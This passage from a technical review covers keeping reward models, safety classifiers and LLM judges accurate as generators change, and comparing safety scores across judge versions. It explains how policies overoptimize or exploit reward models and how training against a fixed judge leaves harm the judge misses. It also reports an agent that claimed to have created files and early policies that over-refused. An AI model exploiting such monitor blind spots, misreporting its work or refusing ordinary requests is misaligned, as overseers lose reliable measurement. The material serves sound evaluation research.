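| Best of several answers, chosen by an early reward model | 54,000 | 70% |
| Policies from the weekly updates | 22,000 | 67% |

This reward model had trained on all three kinds of answer, so it was not out of date for any of them. But better answers are harder to tell apart, and it had also seen fewer comparisons of the newest kind. Retraining an evaluator on better answers may therefore not restore its original accuracy.

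To check whether newer data helped, Bai and colleagues trained two policies with the same settings but different reward models. The first reward model was trained on 44,000 comparisons of the original model's answers, and the second on the same number of comparisons, about 15,000 from each of the three sources. People clearly preferred the second policy, so the benefit did not come from having more data. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of the weekly updates, because a third of the second dataset came from the best-of-several method and the labelers had probably improved over the project.

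The weekly data covered only helpfulness. All the harmlessness comparisons came from earlier stages, so this schedule did not keep the reward model's judgments of harmlessness up to date.

### Meta's weekly batches

Meta's schedule covered safety as well as helpfulness. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the company trained a separate reward model for each and collected human comparisons for both in weekly batches, gathering 1,418,091 in all. It used the reward models to train five successive versions of its chat model. Before each new round of training, people compared answers from the latest models, because a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on answers unlike those it was trained on. The paper cites earlier work for this claim, so other developers cannot use it to predict how fast accuracy will decline.

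Meta held back 1,000 comparisons from each batch as a test set. A developer who does this can check whether the newest reward model still judges the older answers well. But average accuracy can mislead, because it depends on how much the answers differ. Meta's safety reward model was right on 94.3% of comparisons in which people found one answer significantly better, but on only 55.3% of those in which the difference was negligible. If a new policy writes answers that are more alike, average accuracy will fall even if the reward model spots clear differences just as well as before.

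Two further checks take little effort. Meta scored its chat model with a more general reward model, trained on public data, to see whether its own reward models were drifting away from human preferences. It found no drift and suggested that the regular updates might be the reason. It also had people compare the old and new chat models during the next round of labelling, which showed whether the new one was worse.

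### How much old data to keep

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared ways of using the data from successive rounds. They ran four rounds with a policy of 410 million parameters, and a much larger reward model stood in for human labellers. In each round they trained a new reward model from the same starting point, using one of three datasets:

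- only the newest comparisons
- a sample from all rounds, the same size as one round's data
- all the comparisons so far

All three worked much better than a single round. When the policy had moved far from its starting point (a KL divergence above about 200 nats), the first round's true score fell below zero, while the later rounds' scores stayed positive. Keeping all the data worked best. The amount of data was probably the reason, since the mixed sample, which also included old comparisons, did only slightly better than the newest data alone.

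Keeping all earlier comparisons makes each round of training longer than the last. If every round adds N comparisons, four rounds require training on N + 2N + 3N + 4N = 10N in total, compared with 4N for the other two methods. The gains also shrank after three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after four.

Policies that had learned to exploit the old reward model often failed to recover when they continued training with an updated one, so the safest choice was to restart the policy from its original version each round. The models were very small and the labels were simulated, and a developer with a large model may not be able to afford a restart every week.

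Developers can retrain an evaluator from scratch or continue training the existing one. Continuing takes less compute, but in the study of mathematics judges, the judges updated this way were about 4 points less accurate on newer answers than those trained from scratch.

### Adapting to new outputs without new labels

New human labels are the most expensive part of retraining, but a developer can easily collect unlabelled outputs from a new generator. Three methods use these unlabelled outputs to update a reward model.

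#### DIAL: making old and new texts look alike

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) adds two small components to a language model. One learns from labelled old data to predict which answers people prefer. The other learns to distinguish old texts from new ones using the language model's internal representations, and training changes the language model to make this harder. If the representations no longer show which set a text came from, what the first component has learned should apply to both sets.

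Wu and Choudhury also prove a bound on the error:

error on new texts ≤ error on old texts + (K/2) × W

Here, W measures the distance between the two sets of texts, and K limits how sharply the reward can change from one text to another. The proof assumes that the same rule determines which answer is better in both sets, so the method cannot help when the definition of harm has changed.

The table shows how much the method recovered in two tests. The first more closely resembles a change in a generator's writing style. In that test, the old texts were formal rewrites of internet answers, and the new ones were the informal originals.

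| Test | Old labels only | DIAL | Labels for the new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal to informal answers (accuracy) | 67% | 70% | 73% |
| Short arguments to full essays (correlation with human scores) | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.86 |

DIAL recovered more than half of the loss when only the style changed, but less than a fifth when the new texts were longer and harder to judge. On a set of safety comparisons, it raised accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0% with only ten labelled examples. The labelled and unlabelled texts in that test came from the same source, so the result shows that DIAL reduces the number of labels needed but doesn't show that it corrects for drift. None of the tests used a newer generator.

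Making the two sets look alike could also backfire. If a new generator writes far fewer harmful answers than the old one, the method may match some of the new generator's harmless answers to harmful answers from the old one.

#### RLP: treating the most common answer as the best

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, Lang, Huang and Li (2024) train a reward model and a policy in the usual way, then retrain both. In the more successful version of their method, the policy writes ten answers to each prompt and a program groups those with the same meaning. If the largest group has at least half the answers, the method creates a comparison in which an answer from that group is preferred to one from outside it. They retrain the reward model on these comparisons and the original human ones, then train a new policy against it.

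The new policy beat a reference model in 57.4% of human comparisons, compared with 55.1% for the usual method. With 805 test prompts, a difference of 2.3 points could be due to chance, though the new policy also did better than the usual method in three tests with an automatic judge.

The artificial labels matched a simulated human's choice only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The method also relies on the most common answer being good. If the policy has already learned to exploit the reward model, the most common answer may be one that the reward model overrates, and retraining would reinforce the error.

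#### MetaRM: learning from the most relevant old comparisons

A reward model that is out of date may give a new policy's answers nearly identical scores. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MetaRM*, try to restore the differences. Let J measure how far apart the reward model's scores are on the new policy's answers to the same prompt, and L the usual loss on the old human comparisons. Each training step has two parts:

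θ′ = θ + η∇J(θ)

θ_new = θ − α∇L(θ′)

The first part temporarily moves the parameters θ in the direction that spreads out the new scores. The second calculates the usual correction at those temporary values and applies it to the original parameters. In effect, the reward model learns most from the old comparisons that also help it separate the new answers.

Dou and colleagues repeated the process for several rounds without new human labels. The table gives the percentage of 100 prompts on which people preferred the trained policy to the original model. Some of the remaining comparisons were ties.

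| Round | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 44% | 54% |
| 2 | 63% | 65% | 57% |
| 3 | 72% | 69% | 63% |
| 4 | 68% | 65% | 77% |
| 5 | – | – | 69% |

Quality improved for three or four rounds and then seemed to fall. Each drop was small enough to be chance, but quality dropped on all three tasks, and GPT-4's verdicts showed the same pattern. In the chat tasks, the reward was still rising in round 4, so the reward alone could not have shown the developer when to stop. Spreading the scores apart does not ensure that the better answer gets the higher score, and Dou and colleagues acknowledge that they still needed people or GPT-4 to determine when to stop.

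All three methods can delay the need for new labels, but checking whether the updated reward model is accurate still requires a labelled sample of the new outputs.

### Updating safety classifiers

Developers release safety classifiers to the public much less often than weekly. Meta released the first Llama Guard in December 2023 and new versions in April 2024, July 2024 and April 2025. The later versions came out with or soon after Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Llama 4. They also covered more, with version 2 adopting a list of harms from the industry group MLCommons and version 3 adding languages and tool use. Meta added images in a separate variant of version 3 in September 2024, and version 4 handles text and images in a single model. A new version may therefore differ from the old one in its definition of harm as well as its training data.

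Retraining can adapt a classifier to a new definition of harm. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) combined nine datasets with incompatible labels and relabelled all 32,460 examples using a single list of 15 kinds of harm. Training Llama Guard 3 on most of this data raised its accuracy on the rest from 70.0% to 88.2%.

The improvement did not fully carry over to other sources. On texts from two datasets that Mo and colleagues had kept out of training, the retrained Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 66.1, down from 90.5 on the sources used in training. A retrained Qwen3Guard fell from 91.3 to 36.9. A different share of harmful texts could explain some of each drop, but not why Qwen3Guard fell so much further, because both classifiers judged the same texts. A developer who retrains a classifier should test it on sources that the new training data did not include.

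#### Adding a new kind of harm

A classifier trained only on a new kind of harm may become worse at recognising the old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Mo and colleagues try to avoid it by using five small classifiers, each for one area of harm, and a router that selects which of them should check a text. To add a new area, the developer trains one more classifier, leaves the existing ones unchanged and updates the router using a fifth of the full dataset.

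Using a router to send texts to separate classifiers preserved accuracy on specific kinds of harm better than repeatedly training a single classifier on each new area. The system can still forget, however, because the router changes. If the updated router stops sending some texts to the right classifier, the system will miss harm that the unchanged classifier could still detect.

A single model does not always forget its original task when it is extended to new kinds of input. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that its developers extended to records of AI agents' actions, among other inputs. They found no serious forgetting on the original task of judging prompts and answers, where the classifier's average calibration error changed by only 0.04 percentage points.

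#### Updates triggered by unfamiliar inputs

*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a small prompt classifier that updates itself when it detects an unfamiliar prompt. It measures how far the prompt's internal representation is from those of its training examples. If the distance is above a threshold, it updates a small set of added weights. For new kinds of misuse, the classifier reached its best detection rate after a median of two update steps, compared with four for Llama Guard. After all the updates, its median F1 on ordinary prompts was 85%, compared with 80% for the larger version of Llama Guard.

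The method depends on correct labels for the unfamiliar prompts, because an unfamiliar prompt can be harmless. A system that treated every unfamiliar prompt as harmful would learn to block ordinary users who write in an unusual way.

Some operators see too few failures to retrain their evaluators. *LiSA* (2026) considers systems whose mistakes are found only through occasional user reports. It leaves the classifier unchanged and organises the reports into reusable guidance for later decisions. This is quick, but the guidance can cover only mistakes that users have reported.

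### Choosing when to retrain

A simple model shows what a sensible interval depends on. Suppose an evaluator loses r points of accuracy a week after each retraining, and a retraining costs as much as losing one point of accuracy for C weeks. Retraining every T weeks then has an average weekly cost of

C/T + rT/2

The best retraining interval minimizes the sum of the cost of retraining and the average loss of accuracy between retrainings. This interval is T = √(2C/r), where C is the cost of each retraining and r is the rate at which accuracy falls. With C = 50 and r = 1, the best interval is 10 weeks. If accuracy falls four times as fast, the interval only halves, to 5 weeks, because more frequent retraining also costs more.

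The model suits a reward model during training better than a classifier or judge, because the policy changes with every training step. Even then, the number of weeks only approximates how far the policy has moved. If a team doubles its training speed without changing its schedule, the policy moves about twice as far between reward model updates. D2PO, which collects new comparisons during training, ties these updates to the training run instead.

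A classifier or judge faces more sudden changes, since its inputs may hardly change for months and then shift the day a new generator replaces the old one. If a developer retrains the evaluator every 12 weeks and the new generator is released at a random time, the old evaluator judges it for six weeks on average. The developer can avoid this delay by labelling the new generator's outputs before release and retraining if the evaluator does badly on them. This works only if the developer knows about the release in advance, which it may not when another company hosts the generator. Checking before release also misses changes in what users ask for.

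Retraining only after a measured decline avoids unnecessary work, but the evaluator has to get worse before anyone acts. Measuring the decline also takes many labels when harm is rare.

For a classifier or judge, the most practical approach is probably to test it on every new generator, label a random sample at fixed intervals, and retrain when either check shows a loss of accuracy. For a reward model, it makes more sense to plan updates in advance, as Anthropic and Meta did, because the policy is sure to change.

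### How retraining can introduce new errors

Forgetting can affect the policy as well as the evaluator. When Meta trained the third version of its chat model only on answers from the second, the model became worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. Touvron and colleagues report that adding the best answers from all earlier versions solved the problem, but they give no figures. Old examples are useful for an evaluator too, but only while their labels are correct. If the definition of harm changes, the developer has to relabel or remove the affected examples.

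#### Labels from the old evaluator

If a developer uses the existing evaluator to label new outputs for retraining, the new evaluator will learn the old one's mistakes. For example, if the old evaluator misses 40% of a new kind of harm, it will label those outputs harmless, and an evaluator trained on those labels will learn to miss them too. If the developer also uses the old evaluator to label the test set, the new one could reproduce every mistake and still appear 100% accurate.

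Such labels may still be useful. In an experiment by Lang and colleagues, the old reward model's labels were right only 56% of the time, but retraining on them raised the policy's win rate from 46.8% to 48.9%, as scored by an automatic judge. Such a small gain could be chance, and the test measured general helpfulness, so the result is weak support for using the method on rare harms.

Using several models as labellers reduces the problem but does not remove it. Mo and colleagues accepted a label without human review whenever three language models agreed, which happened for 62% of their data, and had people decide the rest. Any mistake that all three models shared therefore went into both the training and test data. People could estimate how common such mistakes are by checking a random sample of the unanimous labels.

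#### A policy that shapes its evaluator's data

When a reward model learns from its own policy's answers, its earlier errors affect which answers people compare. Overrated answers become common, so people see many of them and can correct the error, but underrated answers become rare, and people may never notice that the model underrated them.

For example, suppose 10% of a policy's answers are polite explanations of why it will not help, and the reward model scores them too low. Training reduces their share to 0.1%. If people then compare 10,000 pairs of answers, they will see about 20 such explanations instead of 2,000. A new reward model trained on these comparisons will learn almost nothing about such explanations, however accurate the labels are.

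Anthropic and Meta took steps that limit this problem. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues worried that reinforcement learning would make the policy's answers less varied, so they had people talk to several versions of it at once, from different weeks and different points in training. Meta drew the two answers in each comparison from different versions of its model and varied the randomness used to generate them. Restarting the policy from its original version, as Wolf and colleagues recommend, should also restore some of the lost variety.

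A reward model also depends on the question people answer to produce its training data. For harmlessness, Anthropic asked people to provoke the model and choose the more harmful of its two answers, which steered each conversation towards worse behaviour. The resulting data contained many examples of what to avoid but few good ways to handle a harmful request late in a conversation. Some early policies responded to almost any sensitive question by recommending therapy or professional help. Bai and colleagues doubted that more data of the same kind would fix this and planned to have people choose the best answer instead.

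## Comparing safety scores across model generations

Developers often want to know whether a new model is safer than the last one. If they score both with the same judge, its error rates may differ between the two models. If they retrain or replace the judge, the new scores may be more accurate but are no longer comparable with the old ones.

### A false improvement

Suppose an old model and a new model each produce 100 harmful outputs in 1,000. A frozen judge has a specificity of 0.98 on both, so it wrongly flags 18 of each model's 900 harmless outputs. Its sensitivity is 0.90 on the old model but 0.60 on the new one, which writes harmful outputs in an unfamiliar style. The judge therefore flags 90 + 18 = 108 of the old model's outputs and 60 + 18 = 78 of the new model's. The measured harm rate falls from 10.8% to 7.8%, although the true rate is 10% for both models.

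Now suppose the developer switches to a new judge, with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95 on both models. It flags 85 + 45 = 130 of the new model's outputs, or 13.0%. Harm appears to have increased, because the old model's published score was 10.8%. The new judge would have given the old model 13.0% too, but the developer can discover this only by running the new judge on the old model's outputs.

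The false improvement appeared even though the frozen judge was right about 97% of the old model's outputs and 94% of the new model's. Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge agrees with the true labels on a share r of outputs, its score for a model can be too high or too low by up to 1 − r. At 95% agreement, each score can be off by 5 points, so two models may have to differ by more than 10 points before the judge is certain to rank them correctly.

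### Correcting the measured rate

If the developer knows the judge's error rates, a simple formula recovers the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt it from a 1978 method for imperfect screening tests. Let θ be the true share of harmful outputs and m the share that the judge flags. Flags come from harmful outputs that the judge catches and harmless ones that it flags by mistake:

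m = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (m + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, correcting the new model's score with the frozen judge's current sensitivity (0.60) and specificity (0.98) gives (0.078 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.058 / 0.58, or 10%, which is the true rate. Using the old sensitivity of 0.90 instead gives 0.058 / 0.88, or 6.6%, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected 7.8%.

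The denominator, known as Youden's index or J, measures how well the judge separates harmful outputs from harmless ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags both at the same rate. When J is 0, the measured rate contains no information about harm.

Lee and colleagues show that the formula still works when harm is more or less common in the test than in the labelled sample, a difference that biases several other corrections. They assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same because the judge and its prompt do, but a new generator can make this assumption false.

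A developer with no labels for the new model can at least report a range for the true rate. If the frozen judge's sensitivity on the new model could be from 0.55 to 0.90, the true rate could be from 6.6% to 10.9%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a more formal method, which includes the judge's error rates in the estimate and can let them differ between groups of outputs.

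### Using an old version's error rates for a new one

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, works out when outdated error rates make a comparison worse. Let D be the real change in the harm rate between two models, and let δ be the change in the measured rate that comes only from changes in the judge's errors:

δ = (change in sensitivity) × θ_new + (change in false alarm rate) × (1 − θ_new)

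An uncorrected comparison is then wrong by δ − (1 − J_old) × D. The second term arises because an imperfect judge shrinks real differences. If the old model's true rate is known, correcting the new model's score with the old error rates removes this term but leaves an error of δ / J_old.

In the example, δ is −0.30 × 0.10, or −3.0 points, and J_old is 0.88. The correction increases the error from 3.0 points to 3.4. It is most likely to increase the error when two models are almost equally safe, because there is little shrinkage to remove.

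Li measured the effect on coding agents, where a project's own tests show whether a fix works. Three LLM judges read 35 agents' fixes for 250 software problems without running the code. The agents included 20 pairs of successive versions, which gave 60 comparisons across the three judges. Uncorrected comparisons were wrong by 3.8 points on average. Correcting them with the old version's error rates raised the average error to 19.5 points and made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse.

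The judges were poor, with median J between 0.19 and 0.38, so the correction magnified every error, including random ones, roughly three to five times. Random error explains only part of the increase in average error. When Li simulated judges whose error rates did not depend on the agent, the correction multiplied the average error by about 1.5 to 1.7, compared with 5.2 for the real judges.

On the same problems, the real judges accepted broken fixes 21 to 26 percentage points more often from the more capable half of the agents than from the less capable half. New versions therefore tended to look better than they were. In one case, a new version solved 0.4 percentage points fewer of the problems than its predecessor, but two of the judges scored it 8.0 and 9.6 points higher.

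The tests are imperfect. When GPT-5.5 reviewed a sample of fixes that failed the tests but that most judges accepted, it disputed the test result in 23% of cases. It did not dispute results more often for stronger agents, so test errors probably do not explain the pattern. The pattern also appeared in eight more agents, which were built on different software but tested on the same problems.

A safety judge may be much better at its task than these judges were at theirs. If J were 0.88, the correction would magnify δ by only 14%. The formula still applies to safety tests, but the errors may be smaller.

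A judge can also distort a comparison by applying a stricter standard than the test's. Li had judges assess two customer-service agents, one built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one on GPT-4o. On the retail tasks, Claude's success rate was 9 points higher than GPT-4o's by the benchmark's scoring but 17.8 points lower by that of one judge, GPT-6 Sol. Claude often used a tool and replied to the customer in the same turn, which the agents' policy forbids but the benchmark doesn't penalize. GPT-6 Sol cited this rule in 32% of its reasons for rejecting Claude conversations that the benchmark had counted as successful, and in none of its reasons for rejecting successful GPT-4o conversations. A new model's harmless habit could affect a safety score in the same way.

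### How precise a corrected score is

Corrected scores are uncertain because the developer has to estimate the judge's error rates from a limited number of human labels. Write s for sensitivity, c for specificity, n for the number of outputs the judge scores, and n₁ and n₀ for the numbers of harmful and harmless outputs that people label. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as

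[m(1 − m)/n + (1 − θ)² c(1 − c)/n₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/n₁] / (s + c − 1)²

Running the judge on more outputs reduces only the first term. The other two depend on the number of human labels, and a less accurate judge increases all three by making the denominator smaller.

The table applies this to the example. People label 400 random outputs from each model, and the judge scores an unlimited number. The figures are approximate 95% margins of error, in percentage points, around a true rate of 10%.

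| Method | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±2.9 | ±2.9 |
| Correction formula | ±1.8 | ±3.4 |
| Best weighted combination | ±1.5 | ±2.2 |

For the new model, the correction formula is less precise than using only the human labels. Lee and colleagues calculate that if a judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 95%, the formula is more precise than human labels alone only when between about 6% and 94% of outputs are harmful. If both are 90%, the range narrows to about 17% to 83%. Harm rates in safety tests are often below both ranges.

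Even when neither outcome is rare, using a current judge may not give a more precise estimate than human labels alone. Lee and colleagues found this for all seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. GPT-4.1-mini would have given a more precise estimate on AlpacaEval, where judging was easier.

The last row of the table uses the method that Dorner and colleagues analyse, which gives the judge's verdicts more weight when they are more informative. With the best weight, the method is never less precise than human labels alone. In the example, the judge reduces the number of human labels needed by 72% for the old model but by only 42% for the new one. A stale judge therefore gives a less accurate score and also saves less labelling.

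Even the best combination gives a margin of error of ±2.7 points for the change between the two models. A developer with 400 labels per model would often miss a real 3-point drop.

### Why the saving is often no more than half

Dorner and colleagues proved that a mostly accurate judge can cut the number of labels needed by at most half when it makes at least as many mistakes as the generator produces harmful outputs. The reason is that at most half of the judge's flags can then be correct. Every mistake is either a miss or a false alarm, and every harmful output is either a miss or a catch. So if there are at least as many mistakes as harmful outputs, there must be at least as many false alarms as catches.

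Suppose 1% of outputs are harmful and the judge flags 2%, including all the harmful ones. If a harmful output counts as 1 and a harmless one as 0, the variance of the true labels is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. Every output the judge passes is harmless, so these outputs add no uncertainty. Half of the flagged outputs are harmful, so the label of each has a variance of 0.25. The remaining variance is 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005, about half of the original, and only human labels can reduce it.

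A more accurate judge can replace more human labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the generator, with ε no greater than 1, it can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most 2/ε. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the generator could therefore reduce the number of labels needed by up to three-quarters. A judge can be this accurate when checking an answer is much easier than writing a good one, or when there is enough data to train a specialised evaluator.

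Other methods of overcoming the limit have helped little. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, using a judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped, but the saving stayed below half for the strongest models. Sampling separately from different groups of outputs rarely did better.

The saving may be even smaller when comparing successive versions. The versions tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the comparison depends on the few tasks where they differ. When Li simulated labelling both versions' fixes on 80 coding problems, adding the judge's verdicts reduced the margin of error by only about 5%.

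### What changes when the judge changes

Researchers can measure how a new judge changes a score by giving the old and new judges the same answers. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) did this with four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model. They compared the judges' verdicts with existing labels on four datasets. The labels were mostly human choices between two answers.

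Upgrading the judge usually made little difference to accuracy. In 18 tests comparing neighbouring judges, only the step from the smallest Qwen3 to the next size brought a clear improvement, and only on two datasets. Between neighbouring MiniMax releases, accuracy changed by at most 2.2 points. On one dataset, the largest Qwen3 scored lower than the smallest, at 76.9% compared with 77.9%.

Two safety judges with similar accuracy can produce different harm rates for the same responses, because one might miss harm while the other raises false alarms.

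Stronger judges were less biased by answer order, but they were still biased. Reversing the order of two answers changed 32% of the smallest Qwen3's verdicts and 12% to 15% of the MiniMax judges' verdicts. If a developer always shows the older model's answer first, switching judges could therefore change the measured gap between the models.

A newer judge can be more lenient than the one it replaces, though developers sometimes assume it will be stricter. Zhang and Yang found that Qwen 3.6 scored research proposals about 0.3 standard deviations more leniently than Qwen 3.5. Using Mistral-Small 3.2, the version that gave nearly every proposal the same score, changed 59% of the proposals ranked in the top 30%.

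Giving both versions of a judge the same facts about each proposal did little to reduce the difference between their scores. Differences in factual knowledge were therefore not the main cause, and adding background information to the new judge's prompt is unlikely to restore the old scores.

The same prompt change can also affect two judges differently. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) tested judges on 120 labelled agent runs and found that adding the policy document to the prompt made no difference to a weaker judge but made the strongest one too strict. A developer who changes the judge and the prompt together cannot predict the combined effect by adding up the separately measured effects of each change.

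#### A judge that became unavailable

*OneDayAgent* (2026) reports that an AI agent's score fell from 80.39% to 77.27% when a newer model judged the same work. The researchers first scored the work in March 2026 with Gemini-3-Pro-Preview. That model was no longer available in their test environment by the time of their final experiments in July, so they rescored the March work with Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview.

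The new judge was stricter in several ways. For example, it checked that files existed instead of accepting the agent's claim to have created them. It also recognised some partial successes that the old judge had missed.

The researchers conclude that their July score of 82.1% would probably have been higher under the old judge. This is plausible, but the 3.1-point difference comes from one run of one agent. An agent that always created the files it described would lose fewer points under the new judge, so adding 3.1 points to every new score would not reliably correct for the change of judge.

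#### Changes between repeated runs

Some of the difference between two scores may come from random variation in the judge. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that even judges fixed to one version sometimes changed their verdicts when they rescored the same items. The share of items with changed verdicts varied about 40-fold across judges. One judge, Claude Haiku, changed its verdict on about 0.4% of 5,000 items.

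Lau (2026), in *Same Input, Different Scores*, found substantial variation between repeated runs across five models, even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove most randomness. Developers should therefore run each judge several times on the same outputs before attributing a small difference in scores to a change of judge.

### Linking old and new scores

#### Re-scoring old outputs

A developer can re-score old models only if it has kept their raw outputs and the prompts that produced them. Running the new judge on these outputs scores every model by the same procedure, but the scores may not be equally accurate. A retrained judge may be slightly worse on older outputs, as Singh and colleagues found with mathematics answers.

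Having both judges score both models can expose a problem. In the example, this gives:

| | Old model | New model | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 10.8% | 7.8% | −3.0 points |
| New judge | 13.0% | 13.0% | 0 |

If each judge's error rates were the same for both models, each would measure J times the real change, so both would show a rise, both a fall, or both no change. The results in the table conflict, so unless the difference is due to chance, at least one judge's error rates must have changed. Finding out which judge is wrong requires human labels. Matching results would be only weak evidence of accuracy, because the two judges could have the same weakness.

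#### Converting old scores

If the old outputs are lost, the developer may try to convert the old scores, but adding a fixed number of points does not work, even if both judges' error rates are constant. With the error rates from the example (old judge's sensitivity 0.90), a model with 10% harmful outputs scores 10.8% under the old judge and 13.0% under the new one, a difference of 2.2 points. For a model with 2% harmful outputs, the scores are 3.8% and 6.6%, a difference of 2.8 points.

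The correct conversion is a straight line:

new score = a + (J_new / J_old) × old score

where a is a constant. A developer can estimate the line by having both judges score at least two models with different harm rates. The line is valid for other models only if both judges have the same error rates on all of them.

Converting old scores works less well for individual outputs than for averages. When Zhang and Yang fitted a single conversion to all the old scores, it corrected the average but explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed. The difference between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 scores also changed direction depending on the quality of the proposal. A conversion fitted to one mix of outputs may therefore fail on another, so re-scoring is safer.

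Comparing the two models' outputs directly may be less sensitive to a change of judge than scoring each output separately, a prediction made in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). But choosing the safer of two outputs does not show how often either model causes harm. *The Progress Illusion*, by Xu, Gaur and colleagues, also reports that LLM judges agree poorly with people about which model is better when the two are similar in quality, as successive versions often are.

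#### Labelling a sample from each generation

Human labels for both models are the only remedy that works no matter which judge's error rates have changed. Li recommends choosing prompts at random and labelling both models' outputs for each prompt, so that differences in prompt difficulty cancel out.

Comparing two model versions can still take a lot of labelling. In Li's example, the versions' success rates differ by 5 percentage points and their results differ on a quarter of tasks. Detecting the difference with 80% power takes about 778 labelled pairs, or 613 with help from a fairly good judge. A test with only a few hundred prompts cannot reliably show which of two such versions is better on future tasks.

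Human standards can change too. *EuroExec* (2026), which used experts to grade business decisions, warns that a different group of experts would produce different numbers, and that the original group becomes harder to reach over time. A developer that still has the old outputs can reduce this problem by having the same people label old and new outputs together, without telling them which model wrote each one.

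#### What to publish

A published score should be reported with the judge's exact version, prompt and threshold, because changing any of them can change the score. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also recommends stating whether the score is corrected and, if so, whether the correction uses labels from the same model or another. It advises reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals and, when comparing models, the difference in J between them. If J clearly differs, the models should not share a correction.

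Developers should also record how their software handles verdicts it cannot read. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate each answer, and accuracy rose by up to 32 points after the first round. But their program had counted every unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A and kept no record of how often this happened, so they could not tell how much of the improvement came from the debate.

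OpenAI warns against comparing scores across its system cards and says that its graders have changed, but not by how much. Publishing older models' scores under the current grader would show whether a new model is safer when measured the same way. If the definition of harm has also changed, the developer should re-score the old outputs under the new definition and keep the original scores as a separate series. Otherwise, a model could appear to become more harmful only because the definition became stricter.

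## Oversight that relies on one fixed judge at several stages

Changing a judge makes safety scores hard to compare, so a developer may prefer to keep one judge and use it for everything. Eiras and colleagues note that safety judges are already used in benchmarks, automated attack testing and live filtering. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, add that LLM judges filter training data and supply rewards. Using one judge throughout is cheap and consistent, but if it misses a kind of harm at one stage, it is likely to miss it at every other stage too.

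### What happens to a missed harm

The table follows one frozen judge through a development process.

| Stage | The judge's task | Effect of a missed harm |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Remove harmful training examples | The example stays in the data and the model learns from it |
| Training | Score answers as a reward | Harmful answers earn reward and become more common |
| Choosing a version | Pick the safest of several candidates | A more harmful candidate can win |
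| Release | Decide whether the model passes | The model passes |
| Deployment | Flag harmful outputs | The output reaches the user and nobody reviews it |

The developer might have to choose between one version that produces 40 harmful outputs of a familiar kind and another that produces 50 of a new kind. If the judge catches 90% of the familiar harm and 60% of the new harm, it flags 36 outputs from the first version and 30 from the second, so the developer picks the second, even though it is more harmful.

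Misses in deployment also affect the next judge if the developer trains it on outputs that the old judge flagged, because that data will lack examples of the harm the old judge missed.

### One judge used three times

If three judges each miss 40% of a new kind of harm and their errors are independent, together they would let through 0.4³, or 6.4%, of it. One judge used at all three stages would let through 40%, because it makes the same mistakes each time.

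Different judges usually fall somewhere in between. If two judges have miss rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of harm that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

Gorbett and colleagues use this formula for false claims that two models both accept, but it applies equally to harm that two checks both miss. If each check has a 40% miss rate, the chance that both miss is 0.16 + 0.24ρ, which is 16% if their errors are independent and 40% if they are identical.

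Extra judges help little if some of the harm is undetectable to all of them. For example, every judge might miss the same 20% of the new harm and independently miss a quarter of the rest. Each judge's miss rate is still 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 40%, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is 0.375. Three such judges together would miss 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25³, or 21%, of the new harm, and a hundred would still miss 20%.

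### Why training against the judge is worse

The 40% figure holds only if the judge has not influenced the model it checks. Training against the judge raises the miss rate, because it removes the faults the judge can detect and leaves the rest.

Suppose a model starts with 1,000 harmful outputs in 10,000, and the judge catches 600 of them. Training with the judge as the reward removes 95% of the harmful outputs it catches and none of those it misses. The model now produces 30 harmful outputs that the judge catches and 400 that it doesn't. The judge's miss rate has risen from 40% to 93%, although the judge hasn't changed. The measured harm rate has fallen from 6% to 0.3%, while the true rate has fallen only from 10% to 4.3%.

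This example may be too optimistic, because overoptimization can make the missed harm more common. Using a second judge for the release check would help, but less than its own miss rate suggests. If the two judges share errors as in the previous example, the second misses 0.25 / 0.40 = 62.5% of the harm the first missed. It would catch about 150 of the remaining 400 harmful outputs, compared with 240 if its errors were independent.

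### SURE: a release check under a declared judge

*SURE*, a paper by Han, Jung and Lee for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes a check for model updates. The developer runs the old and new models on the same frozen set of safety prompts and declares which judge will label the answers and how. The check returns a decision to release, block or escalate the update, with a short record of the paired results, the assumptions about the judge and a comparison with human labels.

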